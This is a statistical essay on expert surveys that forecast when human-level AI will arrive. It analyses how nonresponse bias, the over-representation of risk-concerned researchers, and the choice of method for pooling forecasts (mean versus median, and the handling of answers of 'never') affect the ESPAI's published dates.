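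Two surveys with the same invitation and the same kind of selection have equal biases only if the communities also have a similar mix of people. The next table keeps the threefold difference in willingness to answer and the 80% and 40% shares, and changes only how many members of the community are concerned.

| Concerned members in the community | Concerned members in the sample | True share | Survey result | Bias |
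|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 44% | 50% | 6 points |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 96% | 76% | 79% | 3 points |

Selection can distort a survey most when the community has mixed views. If almost everyone is concerned, as one might expect in an AI-safety organisation, over-representing concerned people changes little. Nonresponse shrinks the gap between ordinary researchers (first row) and safety researchers (last row) from a true 32 points to 29, even though concerned people are over-represented in both samples. Between the first two rows, it widens the gap from a true 16 points to 20.

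Correcting only the ESPAI for an excess of concerned respondents would move its date later, which would widen the gap with a safety organisation's date.

### The worst case

The examples depend on a particular assumed link between people's opinions and their willingness to answer. The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, in which researchers work out what the data imply without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond.

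Let r be the response rate and F the share of respondents who expect AI by a given year. If no non-respondent expects it by then, the population share is rF. If every non-respondent does, the share is rF + (1 − r). At a response rate of 15%, the true share therefore lies between

0.15F and 0.15F + 0.85.

The same limits apply to an average probability, because each missing person's probability must lie between 0 and 1. The 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If we assume nothing about the 85% of researchers who did not respond, the average for everyone contacted could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

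The limits on the median date, the year by which half the population expects AI, are even less informative. The lower limit on the share of people expecting AI by a given year never rises above 15%, so the median could be "never". The upper limit starts at 85%, so the median could also be the day of the survey. This happens at any response rate below 50%, because nonrespondents are then a majority and their answers could put the median at any date.

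When the response rate is above 50%, the responses limit where the population's median date can lie, but the possible range can still be wide. At a response rate of 70%, the population's median must lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the respondents' dates. Suppose the respondents' median wait is 20 years and the logarithms of their waits again have a standard deviation of 0.95. The population's median wait could then be anywhere from 12 to 34 years.

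A gap is harder to establish than a single date, since the missing people in A and B could err in opposite directions. If both surveys have response rate r, the data alone prove that A has the larger share only when

F_A − F_B > (1 − r) / r.

At a 90% response rate, the two groups of respondents must differ by more than 11 points, and at 70%, by more than 43 points. At 50% or below, no difference is large enough. By this standard, none of the surveys in the first table could show even which of two communities expects AGI sooner.

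The worst case, in which every silent researcher holds the same extreme view, is implausible, but it shows how much of a conclusion rests on assumptions about the missing people. Here, almost all of it does. Slightly stronger assumptions greatly reduce the possible error. Suppose again that 10% of researchers are concerned, and that 80% of them and 40% of the others expect AI by 2040. At a 15% response rate, concerned researchers can make up at most two-thirds of the sample, which happens if all of them answer. The survey would then show 67% instead of 44%, an error of 23 points. At a 70% response rate, they can make up at most 14% of the sample, and the survey can overstate the share expecting AI by 2040 by no more than two points.

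So a high response rate is useful because it limits how much selection can distort a comparison. In the example, concerned people cannot be three times as likely to answer once the overall rate passes 40%, because at 40% that ratio already requires all of them to answer. A low rate allows more distortion but doesn't show that any has occurred.

Worst-case reasoning is more useful for people who start a survey and then stop, because there are few of them. Grace applies it to the 2023 questions about human extinction. She supposes that the 5% of people who left early were the least concerned, and that the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the later question. The true medians would then lie at about the 47th and 45th percentiles of the answers received, where the answer was still 5%. This is a strong reply to the claim that people leaving early inflated the results, but the absence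 of the much larger number who never began could still have inflated them.

### Why a large sample does not help

More responses reduce sampling error, but the number of respondents does not appear in the formula for nonresponse bias.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, put the relationship in a form that shows how little selection it takes to spoil a large sample. Let f be the fraction of the population that answers, σ the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ the correlation between answering (1 for yes, 0 for no) and opinion. Then

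error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ.

This is the covariance formula with each person's actual response in place of their probability of responding. In the two-type example with a threefold difference, f is 0.15 and σ is about 0.50. The square root is 2.38, so a correlation of only 0.05, too small to see in a scatter plot, is enough to produce a six-point error.

Meng also asked how large a random sample would have the same average accuracy. In the example, the 1,714 answers to the HLMI question would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of fewer than 70 people who all replied. In Meng's own application, to polling before the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about 0.005 reduced the accuracy of some 2.3 million responses to about that of a random sample of 400.

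The usual confidence interval does not account for this selection, and a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the error. For a share near 50%, 1,714 answers give a margin of about plus or minus 2.4 points. The interval in the example would run from roughly 48% to 52%, while the true share is 44%. A survey of 250 people with the same selection would have a margin of about six points, so its interval would just include the true share.

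In Meng's formula, a lower response rate increases the error if the correlation stays the same, because the square root grows as f falls. But when everyone becomes less likely to answer by the same proportion, the correlation shrinks too, and the error does not change. In the example, a fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% would reduce the correlation from 0.05 to 0.04 and leave the error at six points.

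### Is there a minimum acceptable rate?

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. This is the covariance argument, and the worst-case limits confirm that it can't be ruled out at a 15% response rate. Critics in the same discussion also said that nonresponse becomes worrying at about 70%, and mentioned medical journals that ask authors for response rates of 60% or more.

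This is a reasonable warning but a poor test of validity. A survey with a 70% response rate can still be badly wrong if the missing 30% differ enough from those who answered, and one with a 10% rate can be almost unbiased. The only natural mathematical boundary is 50%, below which the missing answers could put the median anywhere, but we can't use that boundary to judge how large the bias is likely to be.

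Evidence from other surveys supports this. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva (2008) collected 59 studies that had independent information about nonrespondents, such as official records or later interviews, and compared respondents with the full sample on 959 estimates. Some of the biases were large, but the response rate was a poor predictor of their size. Much of the variation was between questions in the same survey, which had the same or nearly the same response rate.

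That result is only limited reassurance about the ESPAI, because most of the surveys that Groves and Peytcheva examined had much higher response rates. Applying their finding to rates of 4% to 22% is an extrapolation. The finding is also a reason to judge bias question by question rather than for a survey as a whole. If concern about AI is only weakly related to timelines, over-representation of concerned researchers could distort the answers about extinction but barely affect the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different possibility, that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Worried and optimistic researchers might give similar dates even if they give opposite answers about risk.

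A strict 70% rule would also exclude every survey in the first table. Readers would then have to rely on what AI researchers tell their friends and colleagues. That evidence comes from a selected group too, and no one can calculate its response rate because there is no list of invitees.

AI Impacts defends its response rate as ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%. Larger mailings tended to have lower rates, and Hamilton expected a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace and colleagues add that low rates are common in surveys of specialised groups such as scientists. The ESPAI's 15% in 2023 is above Hamilton's figure for a mailing of about that size, and its 10% in 2024 is in line with it. The first table shows a similar pattern, with rates of 20% or more for the surveys with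 fewer than 3,000 invitees, but Michael's 5% from a population of 6,323 does not fit.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the organisers did an unusually poor job of getting replies, but it doesn't show that the bias is low. A typical response rate would be reassuring only if typical surveys had little nonresponse bias on questions like this one, and we can't tell that from Hamilton's response rates. A survey about the future of AI may also attract people with strong opinions more than an ordinary customer survey does. Since the analysis dates from 2003, it may be a poor guide to how researchers treat unexpected emails today.

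Grace also compares the ESPAI's 15% response rate with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues obtained. The difference is weak evidence that the ESPAI has less bias, because a survey answered by a random 4% of people would be less biased than one answered by a selective 15%. Her stronger points are that O'Donovan's team did not choose its survey population transparently, and that its report does not seem to mention efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The link between people's opinions and whether they answer matters more than the response rate, and the ESPAI's fixed list of venues and vague invitation can weaken that link.

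### Can nonresponse explain the shift from 2023 to 2024?

The ESPAI's HLMI date moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 waves, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Nonresponse can distort a comparison between two waves as it can one between two communities, and the example gives a rough idea of how much of the shift nonresponse could produce.

Suppose opinions did not change and concerned researchers were three times as likely as other researchers to answer in 2023. If everyone became a third less likely to answer in 2024, the bias would be the same in both waves and the estimated AGI date would not change.

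Suppose instead that concerned researchers answered as often as before, at 37.5%, and that the whole fall in the response rate came from the others, whose rate dropped from 12.5% to about 7%. The concerned researchers' share of the sample would grow from 25% to 37.5%, and the survey would show 55% expecting AI by 2040 instead of 50%. If each year corresponds to two percentage points, this moves the date about two and a half years earlier.

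To produce the full five years, the survey's figure would have to rise by ten points, which would require concerned researchers to make up half of the 2024 sample. For that to happen, 50% of concerned researchers would have to answer, up from 37.5% a year earlier, while the response rate among the others fell by more than half, to 5.6%. Concerned researchers would then be nine times as likely to answer as the others, up from three times.

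Such a change is possible but would be surprising in 14 months. Nonresponse could plausibly explain some of the shift, but much less plausibly all of it. However, this calculation depends on the invented shares of 10%, 80% and 40%. If the two types of researcher disagreed more about dates, a smaller change in who answered would be enough to produce the whole shift.

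## Whether researchers worried about AI risk are more likely to answer

Nobody has measured the threefold difference in willingness to answer that the examples above assume. The figure comes from an online argument about the 2023 ESPAI, in which a defender of the survey offered it as an extreme case. The suspicion behind it has three parts:

- Researchers who worry about AI risk recognise the organisers, or can guess what the survey is about.
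- They therefore answer more often than their colleagues do.
- They also expect AI sooner, so their extra answers make the group's date too early.

A higher response rate among researchers worried about AI risk would change the estimated date only if their timelines differed from everyone else's, so the two claims need separate evidence. Worried researchers might be more likely to answer even if they don't recognise the organisers, since interest in the subject could be enough to draw them to a survey about "the future of AI progress".

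### The critics' case and the replies

The argument began in January 2024 with the comment about nonresponse under Grace's announcement of the 2023 results. The critic objected to the low response rate, considered the subject loaded, and thought that people who knew AI Impacts' earlier surveys would be more eager to take this one. The critic also thought respondents were likely to be younger, less well paid and more often academics than the people who declined. A computer science professor had told the critic that the reported level of concern did not match conversations with friends and colleagues in the field.

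One of the organisers replied that the invitation had not revealed the topic in that much detail, and asked why an impression of researchers' views would be less biased than the survey.

Another participant estimated how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similar disaster. If such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. The participant thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because nothing in the invitation would obviously cause it and response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. With a factor of 1.5, the true share could be 30%, or 50% if unconcerned researchers were more likely to answer.

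The figure of 1.5 could be too low, because an interest in the future of AI has more to do with this survey than a person's employer or seniority does. Demographic differences would be a reasonable starting point for a trait that had little to do with the survey. Neither side had any data on what nonrespondents think.

The same participant argued that nonresponse distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the figures for a single year. That is true if the same kinds of people decline to answer each time, which is less likely when different organisers survey different communities.

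Another survey gives some support to the professor's impression. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that when more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This does not contradict the ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. The ESPAI's respondents have similar priorities. In 2024, 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

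### What the invitation gave away

Besides keeping the invitation vague, AI Impacts tried to attract people of all opinions by offering $50, or an equivalent donation, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. It also sent an advance announcement inviting questions, followed by at least four reminders.

The emails still contained clues. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the messages included some of the organisers' names, their affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn) and links to past surveys. They add that recipients were increasingly likely to know of the survey already, because earlier waves had been widely publicised and many researchers had taken part.

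Grace doubts that the links alerted many people to the questions about extinction. One led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the other to a page on the 2022 results where risk comes up only some way down. This makes it less likely that the links biased the answers about risk, but they could still have biased the answers about dates, because anyone who followed the link to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* would have learned at once that the survey was about timelines.

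In 2022, Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last two were known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI. Every combination of logos she tried had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, since she used small batches and changed other parts of the email as she went.

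Even a careful version would have revealed little, because a logo can change who answers without much effect on how many do. Suppose that 10% of researchers are concerned about AI risk and that everyone answers at a rate of 8%. If a logo doubles the concerned group's rate to 16%, the overall rate becomes

0.10 × 16% + 0.90 × 8% = 8.8%,

which is within the range that Grace observed. Yet concerned researchers would now make up 18% of the sample instead of 10%. Comparing the answers under each logo would be more informative than comparing the response rates.

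Grace also points out that in 2016, when few people had heard of AI Impacts, the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023 and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%. In the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned her by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. This is a very rough indication of how many respondents knew of her, because most people who recognise an organiser would have no reason to say so.

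The expansion from two venues to six in 2023 allows a better check, because dates can be compared between the old and new venues. Authors from the four new venues were less likely to have received an earlier survey. If familiarity with the ESPAI attracted people with early timelines, authors at NeurIPS and ICML, where AI Impacts had recruited before, should have given earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' HLMI dates differed by only a quarter of a year. Their FAOL dates differed by six years, but those dates are much further away and fewer people gave them. The check is imperfect, since researchers publish at different venues in different years and can hear about a survey without being invited to it.

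### People who stay away on purpose

Selection can also occur when people dislike the survey and leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages of questions, and human extinction came up only on the third.

Leaving these people out can't have moved the date far unless their timelines were extreme, because they were only 15% of those who opened the survey. If they would have given HLMI a 30% chance by 2047, compared with respondents' 50%, including them would lower the group's probability by three points (0.15 × 20). The date would then be about a year and a half later, again assuming that the probability rises by two points a year.

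Grace argues that if many researchers had declined because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who started would have left on reaching such questions, but about 95% of them finished. This is a reasonable argument, but people who are ten minutes into a survey and will get $50 for finishing it have more reason to continue than people deciding whether to open an email have to start.

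In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link where they could explain why they did not want to take part, and only 12 used it. Among other reasons, two cited wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely support for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this could suggest that about 10% of nonrespondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks the figure is unlikely to be so high. Even if the 12 were a random sample of nonrespondents, two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%.

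With a response rate of 15%, the objectors who make up her 10% of nonrespondents would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If they gave HLMI by 2047 a probability 20 percentage points lower than other researchers did, their absence would raise the survey's figure by about 1.7 points and make its date for HLMI a little under a year too early.

Most people who ignore a survey probably have more ordinary reasons than objecting to questions about extinction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a paid survey from May 2024 of researchers who had published at the same six venues in the same year as the 2023 ESPAI's invitees. The invitation described its topic only as related to AI, and 6.2% of the 9,407 people who received it took part. A neutral email can therefore have a very low response rate without any such objection. The ESPAI's rate was more than twice as high. Payment, reminders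 and recognition of the survey may each have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### How respondents differed from nonrespondents

After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They recorded each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year and type of employer, making their best guess where necessary. The published results use two kinds of ratio, so the last column below converts them into approximate response rates.

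| Group | Published result | Response rate, if 15% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Industry workers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |

These differences are moderate. The ratio for women is also uncertain because women made up only about a tenth of each sample, so it is based on a few dozen people.

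The shortage of senior authors can be explained without AI risk. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports a survey in which NeurIPS 2021 authors estimated how likely their papers were to be accepted. The response rate was 21% among authors senior enough to be invited to oversee the reviewing, and about 30% among those not invited to review or oversee. The first rate is about 70% of the second, close to the ESPAI's 69%.

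Earlier surveys of the same field found smaller differences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 people who answered the 2016 survey with 399 who did not, and found little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 91% of respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues were men, compared with 89% of nonrespondents, and that there was no evidence of a worrying level of response bias.

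These comparisons all concern demographics, so they would reveal selection by opinion only if people with different opinions also differed in gender, region, seniority or employer. Suppose concerned researchers were equally common in every row of the table above and three times as likely to answer as their colleagues. This selection would put the survey six points off, as in the two-type example, without changing any figure in the table. The 2016 paper states that its comparison rules out a large bias from the traits it measured, but not from others.

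The comparison can show whether the missing groups have different timelines. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors had no statistically significant association with people's answers about when HLMI would arrive or how good it would be. But for citations, and again for time in the field, they divided only 200 to 230 people into four groups. If the logarithms of people's waits have a standard deviation of 0.95, as before, two groups of 55 could differ by around 40% in their typical wait without the difference being statistically significant. For example, one group could expect HLMI in 20 years and the other in 28.

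The shortage of industry workers among respondents may even make the survey's date too late if industry workers are less sceptical of explosive growth than academics, as the company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were. As an invented example, suppose that industry workers are 30% of the people contacted and would give HLMI by 2047 a probability ten points higher than academics would. They would make up only 19% of respondents, and restoring their share to 30% would raise the group's probability by about one point and make the date half a year earlier. However, researchers at frontier companies may have little in common with other industry workers.

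### Restoring the share of respondents from Asia

Region is the only trait for which Grace and colleagues published differences in both response rates and forecast dates, so a rough correction is possible.

Of the 1,609 HLMI respondents with a known region of undergraduate study, 624 had studied in Asia, or 38.8%. As a group, they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If people who studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the base rate, their share of the people contacted would be

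38.8% / 0.84 = 46.2%.

Treating the group's date as a weighted average of the two regional dates, the correction is the missing share times the difference in dates:

(0.462 − 0.388) × 11 years = 0.8 years.

Including the missing researchers would therefore make the HLMI date about ten months earlier, whereas the critics suspect it would make the date later. Respondents who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median probability of extinction or a similar disaster (10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe), so their low response rate makes the sample look less worried, as well as making its HLMI date later.

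The calculation combines two different definitions of region. In the paper, the 84% refers to people in Asia, while the 11 years refers to people who took their first degree there. Grace later described both in terms of undergraduate study. Many researchers study in one region and work in another, so the two groups differ. If people who studied in Asia and then moved away answered as often as everyone else, the missing share and the correction would both be smaller.

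The correction also assumes that nonrespondents who studied in Asia have the same timelines as respondents who studied there. But the conclusion that region matters little for the overall date is fairly safe, because people who studied in Asia would have to be 84% of the researchers contacted to move the date by five years.

### How much respondents had thought about AI

The ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI would be developed, and how much to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On timing, 7.6% answered "a great deal" (described in the survey as "This has been a particular interest of mine"), and on social impacts 10.3% did. Grace uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI-safety community. She accepts that such people are probably more likely to take part, because they often know about the survey,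 and a few wrote to check that their safety-interested colleagues had received an invitation.

Other answers also suggest that people committed to AI safety did not dominate the sample. In 2023, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, and 39% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

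The interest measures make it possible to estimate how much the keenest respondents could have moved the date. If a group makes up a share q of the sample and is k times as likely to answer as everyone else, its true share is

q / [k − (k − 1)q].

With q = 10.3% and k = 3, the true share is 3.7%, so the group is over-represented by 6.6 percentage points. Suppose its members give HLMI a probability 40 points higher than other researchers do, the same difference as in the two-type example. The survey's figure is then 2.6 points too high (0.066 × 40), and its date is 1.3 years too early.

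The choice of 10.3% matters, however. People who had thought "a lot" about the subject, enough to have their own views, might also be more willing to answer. A table in the paper's appendix puts 1,113 respondents in the top two categories, or about 40% of the sample. That table is doubtful, because it has 71% of this group giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while the next table gives people who had thought more a median of 5%. Both cannot be right. Taking the 40% at face value gives a larger bias:

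| Over-represented group | Share of respondents | Date too early if 1.5 times as likely to answer | Date too early if 3 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought "a great deal" | 10.3% | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" | 40% | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |

All four figures would be half as large if the difference in opinion were 20 points instead of 40.

Grace's strongest argument avoids these assumptions. She looks only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have answered out of concern about AI risk, and probably few of them knew of the organisers. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so the overall figure does not depend on the respondents most concerned about AI risk.

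This check has two weaknesses even as evidence about risk. It removes people who may have answered because they were worried, but it can't add people who didn't answer because they found the subject silly. A median is also insensitive to changes in the sample when many people give the same round number. Grace reports that the 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, the same as the median, so the sample could change noticeably without moving the median.

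More importantly for timelines, the check covers risk, not dates. The HLMI date comes from averaging everyone's probabilities, so unlike the 5% median, it changes whenever the mix of respondents does. Grace and colleagues split the HLMI dates by region, citations and time in the field, but not by how much people had thought about AI. The data are public, and AI Impacts released open-source code with its December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, so an analyst could calculate the HLMI date for people who had thought little about when HLMI would arrive. If that date were close to 2047, over-representation of enthusiasts could hardly explain the headline date.

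### Do worried researchers expect AI sooner?

If worried researchers are more likely to answer, this would make a survey's dates too early only if those researchers also expect AGI sooner. The regional results fit this, since people who had studied in Asia gave both earlier dates and higher probabilities of disaster. But a pattern across regions may not hold among individuals within a region, and individuals decide whether to answer.

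An influx of worried respondents is a poor explanation for the largest shift in the ESPAI's history. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If a growing surplus of worried researchers had pulled the date earlier, both risk figures should have risen.

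The next shift is harder to interpret. The 2023 figures below come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio.

| Result | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Would feel most optimistic with slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Would feel most optimistic with faster AI progress | 39% | 34% |
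| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

The median probability of extinction doubled, as it might if more worried researchers had answered, but the mean rose by only two points. The share preferring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, although the total preferring slower progress hardly changed. In the two-type example, nonresponse could produce the whole five-year shift in the HLMI date only if concerned researchers went from a quarter of the sample to half. A change that large should have shown up in the total preferring slower progress and in the answers about safety research, but neither moved by more than two points. An influx of people excited about AI does not fit the results either, because support for faster progress fell.

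This evidence is about changes in selection between waves. If worried researchers were overrepresented by the same amount in every wave, every date would be too early, but these trends would not be affected.

### What this means for a gap

The critics are right that nobody has ruled out selection by opinion. The demographic comparison could not detect it directly, the logo trial was too crude, and the reassuring comparison of respondents by how much thought they had given the subject concerns risk, not timelines. AI Impacts has the stronger argument about the size of the bias. Shifting the HLMI date by more than about four years would require a large group of keen respondents, a threefold difference in willingness to answer and a very large difference in timelines, all at once. A bias of about a year seems more likely, and the shortage of respondents from Asia and from industry may cancel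 much of it.

A year or so is small compared with the eight-year gap between the ESPAI's date of 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute expert panel's date of 2050. Removing a surplus of worried respondents from the ESPAI would move its date later and narrow the gap slightly. However, this would correct only the ESPAI's side of the comparison, and the ESPAI's safeguards and checks provide no information about selection in the institute's panel.

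## Averaging probability curves versus taking the median

Even if everyone in two communities answered, an analyst would still have to combine each community's answers into a single timeline. Several methods are reasonable, and the choice of method can affect which community appears to expect AGI sooner.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

The ESPAI's fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms cover different points on the timeline. Combining the answers requires estimating what each person would have said at the other points, so AI Impacts fits gamma curves. Comparing survey waves also requires curves, because "20 years from now" is a different calendar year in each wave.

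Adamczewski found that the worst-fitting curves pass almost exactly through two of a respondent's three points but far from the third, which is always the point for 10% or 90%, never 50%.

He blames the use of squared differences, which count a ten-point error the same wherever it occurs. A curve at 60% where the respondent said 50% has about the same squared error as a curve at 99.98% where the respondent said 90%. Yet going from 90% to 99.98% turns a one-in-ten chance that AI has still not arrived into one in 5,000. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

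L = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the respondent's probability at a point, q is the curve's, and the sum runs over the three points. The loss is lowest when q equals p. Replacing 90% with 99.98% raises it above that minimum by about 26 times as much as replacing 50% with 60%.

Switching to other standard curves changed the pooled result as little as switching to his own "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points, even though he judged the original fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. He says he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that averaging dilutes the errors. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in some year, the average is only 1.5 points too high. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, and the fits are best around 50%, where the headline date comes from.

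### Four ways to combine the curves

Let Fᵢ(t) again be the probability that member i of a group gives to AI having arrived within t years. Mean pooling, the ESPAI's rule, averages these probabilities for each year, while median pooling takes the middle one:

F_median(t) = median of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t).

An analyst can also choose a probability p and combine the years at which people reach it. If tᵢ(p) is the number of years until member i's curve reaches p, the average is

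t_mean(p) = [t₁(p) + t₂(p) + … + tₙ(p)] / n,

and repeating this for every p gives a complete curve.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root:

O(t) = { [F₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t))] × … × [Fₙ(t) / (1 − Fₙ(t))] }^(1/n).

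The pooled probability is then O(t) / [1 + O(t)].

Averaging probabilities and averaging years usually produce different curves, but taking the median produces the same curve either way. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason. He thought this equivalence was probably a theorem but had no proof, and asked readers to send him one.

A member gives AI at least a 50% chance by 2045 exactly when that member's 50% date is 2045 or earlier. In a group with an odd number of members, if a majority meet this condition, the median probability for 2045 is at least 50% and the median 50% date is 2045 or earlier; otherwise, neither is true. The same argument works for every other year and probability, so taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median date for each probability, even when members' curves cross.

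If the number of respondents is even, analysts usually average the two middle values, which can make the curves differ slightly. Among hundreds of respondents the two middle values are almost equal, so this makes no practical difference.

### The same two groups under each rule

Suppose that every forecaster thinks AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year, as long as it has not arrived already. One number, the wait m until the probability reaches 50%, then determines the whole curve:

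F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

This is a gamma curve with shape k = 1. The probability is 50% after m years, 75% after 2m and 87.5% after 3m.

Groups A and B have three members each. All three members of A give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 22 years. The members of B give it a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 500 years, respectively.

| Group and rule | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
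|---|---|---|---|
| A, any rule | 3 | 22 | 73 |
| B, median pooling | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| B, mean pooling | 3 | 27 | 870 |
| B, geometric mean of odds | 7 | 34 | 84 |
| B, averaging years | 27 | 177 | 587 |

B expects AGI two years sooner than A under median pooling, but five years later than A under mean pooling. The order changes even though the analyst treats both groups the same way, so using the same rule for two surveys is not enough to establish which group expects AGI sooner. The "difference in opinion" term in the earlier formula for a gap also depends on which pooling method the analyst chooses.

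After 27 years, B's members give probabilities of 85%, 61% and 4%, which average 50%. The member with the 500-year wait lowers the average, but the median would be the same if that person had said 50 years or 5,000. The effect on the average is much larger at the 90% level. When the average reaches 90%, the other two members are practically certain that AGI has arrived, so the third member's probability must be 70%, which takes about 870 years.

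Mean and median pooling both put group B's 10% date about three years away, almost the same as group A's. Whether the groups seem to agree therefore depends on both the pooling rule and the probability an analyst reports.

Mean pooling can also give an earlier date than the median. If a group's three members put the 50% point 2, 22 and 30 years away, the median is 22 years but mean pooling gives 11. In a small group, one extremely early forecast can move the mean-pooled date as much as one extremely late forecast can.

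### People who answer "never"

Some people do not think machines will ever reach the level in question. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues took answers to the fixed-probabilities question such as "never" and "infinity" and replaced them with 100 million years. In 2022 they had used the highest year any other respondent gave. They report that the choice of limit did not affect their 2023 analysis.

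This is expected with mean pooling. If B's third member answers "never" instead of 500 years, B's 50% date moves from 27 to 29 years away. It makes no further difference whether the analyst enters "never" as 10,000 years or 100 million, because either number puts that person's probability close to zero for the next few decades.

The later part of the curve is less reliable. Two of B's three members can raise the average to only about 67%, so the group doesn't reach 90% for about 174 million years, and that figure depends entirely on the number the analyst entered. In a large survey, the mean-pooled 90% date is meaningless if more than a tenth of respondents say AI will never arrive.

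Averaging years fails even at low probabilities. About 860 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities form, so a single answer of 100 million years raises the average by about 116,000 years. Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 answers show what happens:

| Question and probability | Median answer (years) | Mean answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41 |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 |
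| HLMI, 90% | 50 | 457,000 |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 | 508,000 |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 | 784,000 |
| FAOL, 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 |

About four answers of "never" would be enough to produce the mean of 457,000 years. The mean of 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI is too low to include any answers of "never", but it is 65 times the median because a few people gave very large numbers.

Taking the geometric mean of the years would reduce the problem but not solve it, because the result would still depend on the number the analyst enters for "never". The geometric mean of B's original answers at the 50% point is 46 years. If the third member instead says "never" and the analyst enters 100 million years, the mean rises to about 2,700 years.

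Müller and Bostrom left these answers out, but this can make a community with many sceptics look much more optimistic than it is, because the result describes only people who expect AGI to arrive at some point. Without its third member, for example, B's mean-pooled date would be 14 years away instead of 29. Median pooling can include these answers without inventing a number for them, because "never" counts as later than any year.

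### How much pooling matters in the ESPAI

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey gives these dates:

| Answers | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows follow AI Impacts' method. His HLMI date matches the published one, but his FAOL date is six years earlier than the paper's 2116. For the last row, he also used his flexible curves and resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

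He combined the questions because he thinks they ask about the same event in two ways, and because readers tend to pick one. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. The combined date corrects for this tendency to rely on one question, but it cannot be compared with another survey's date for a task-based definition of AGI.

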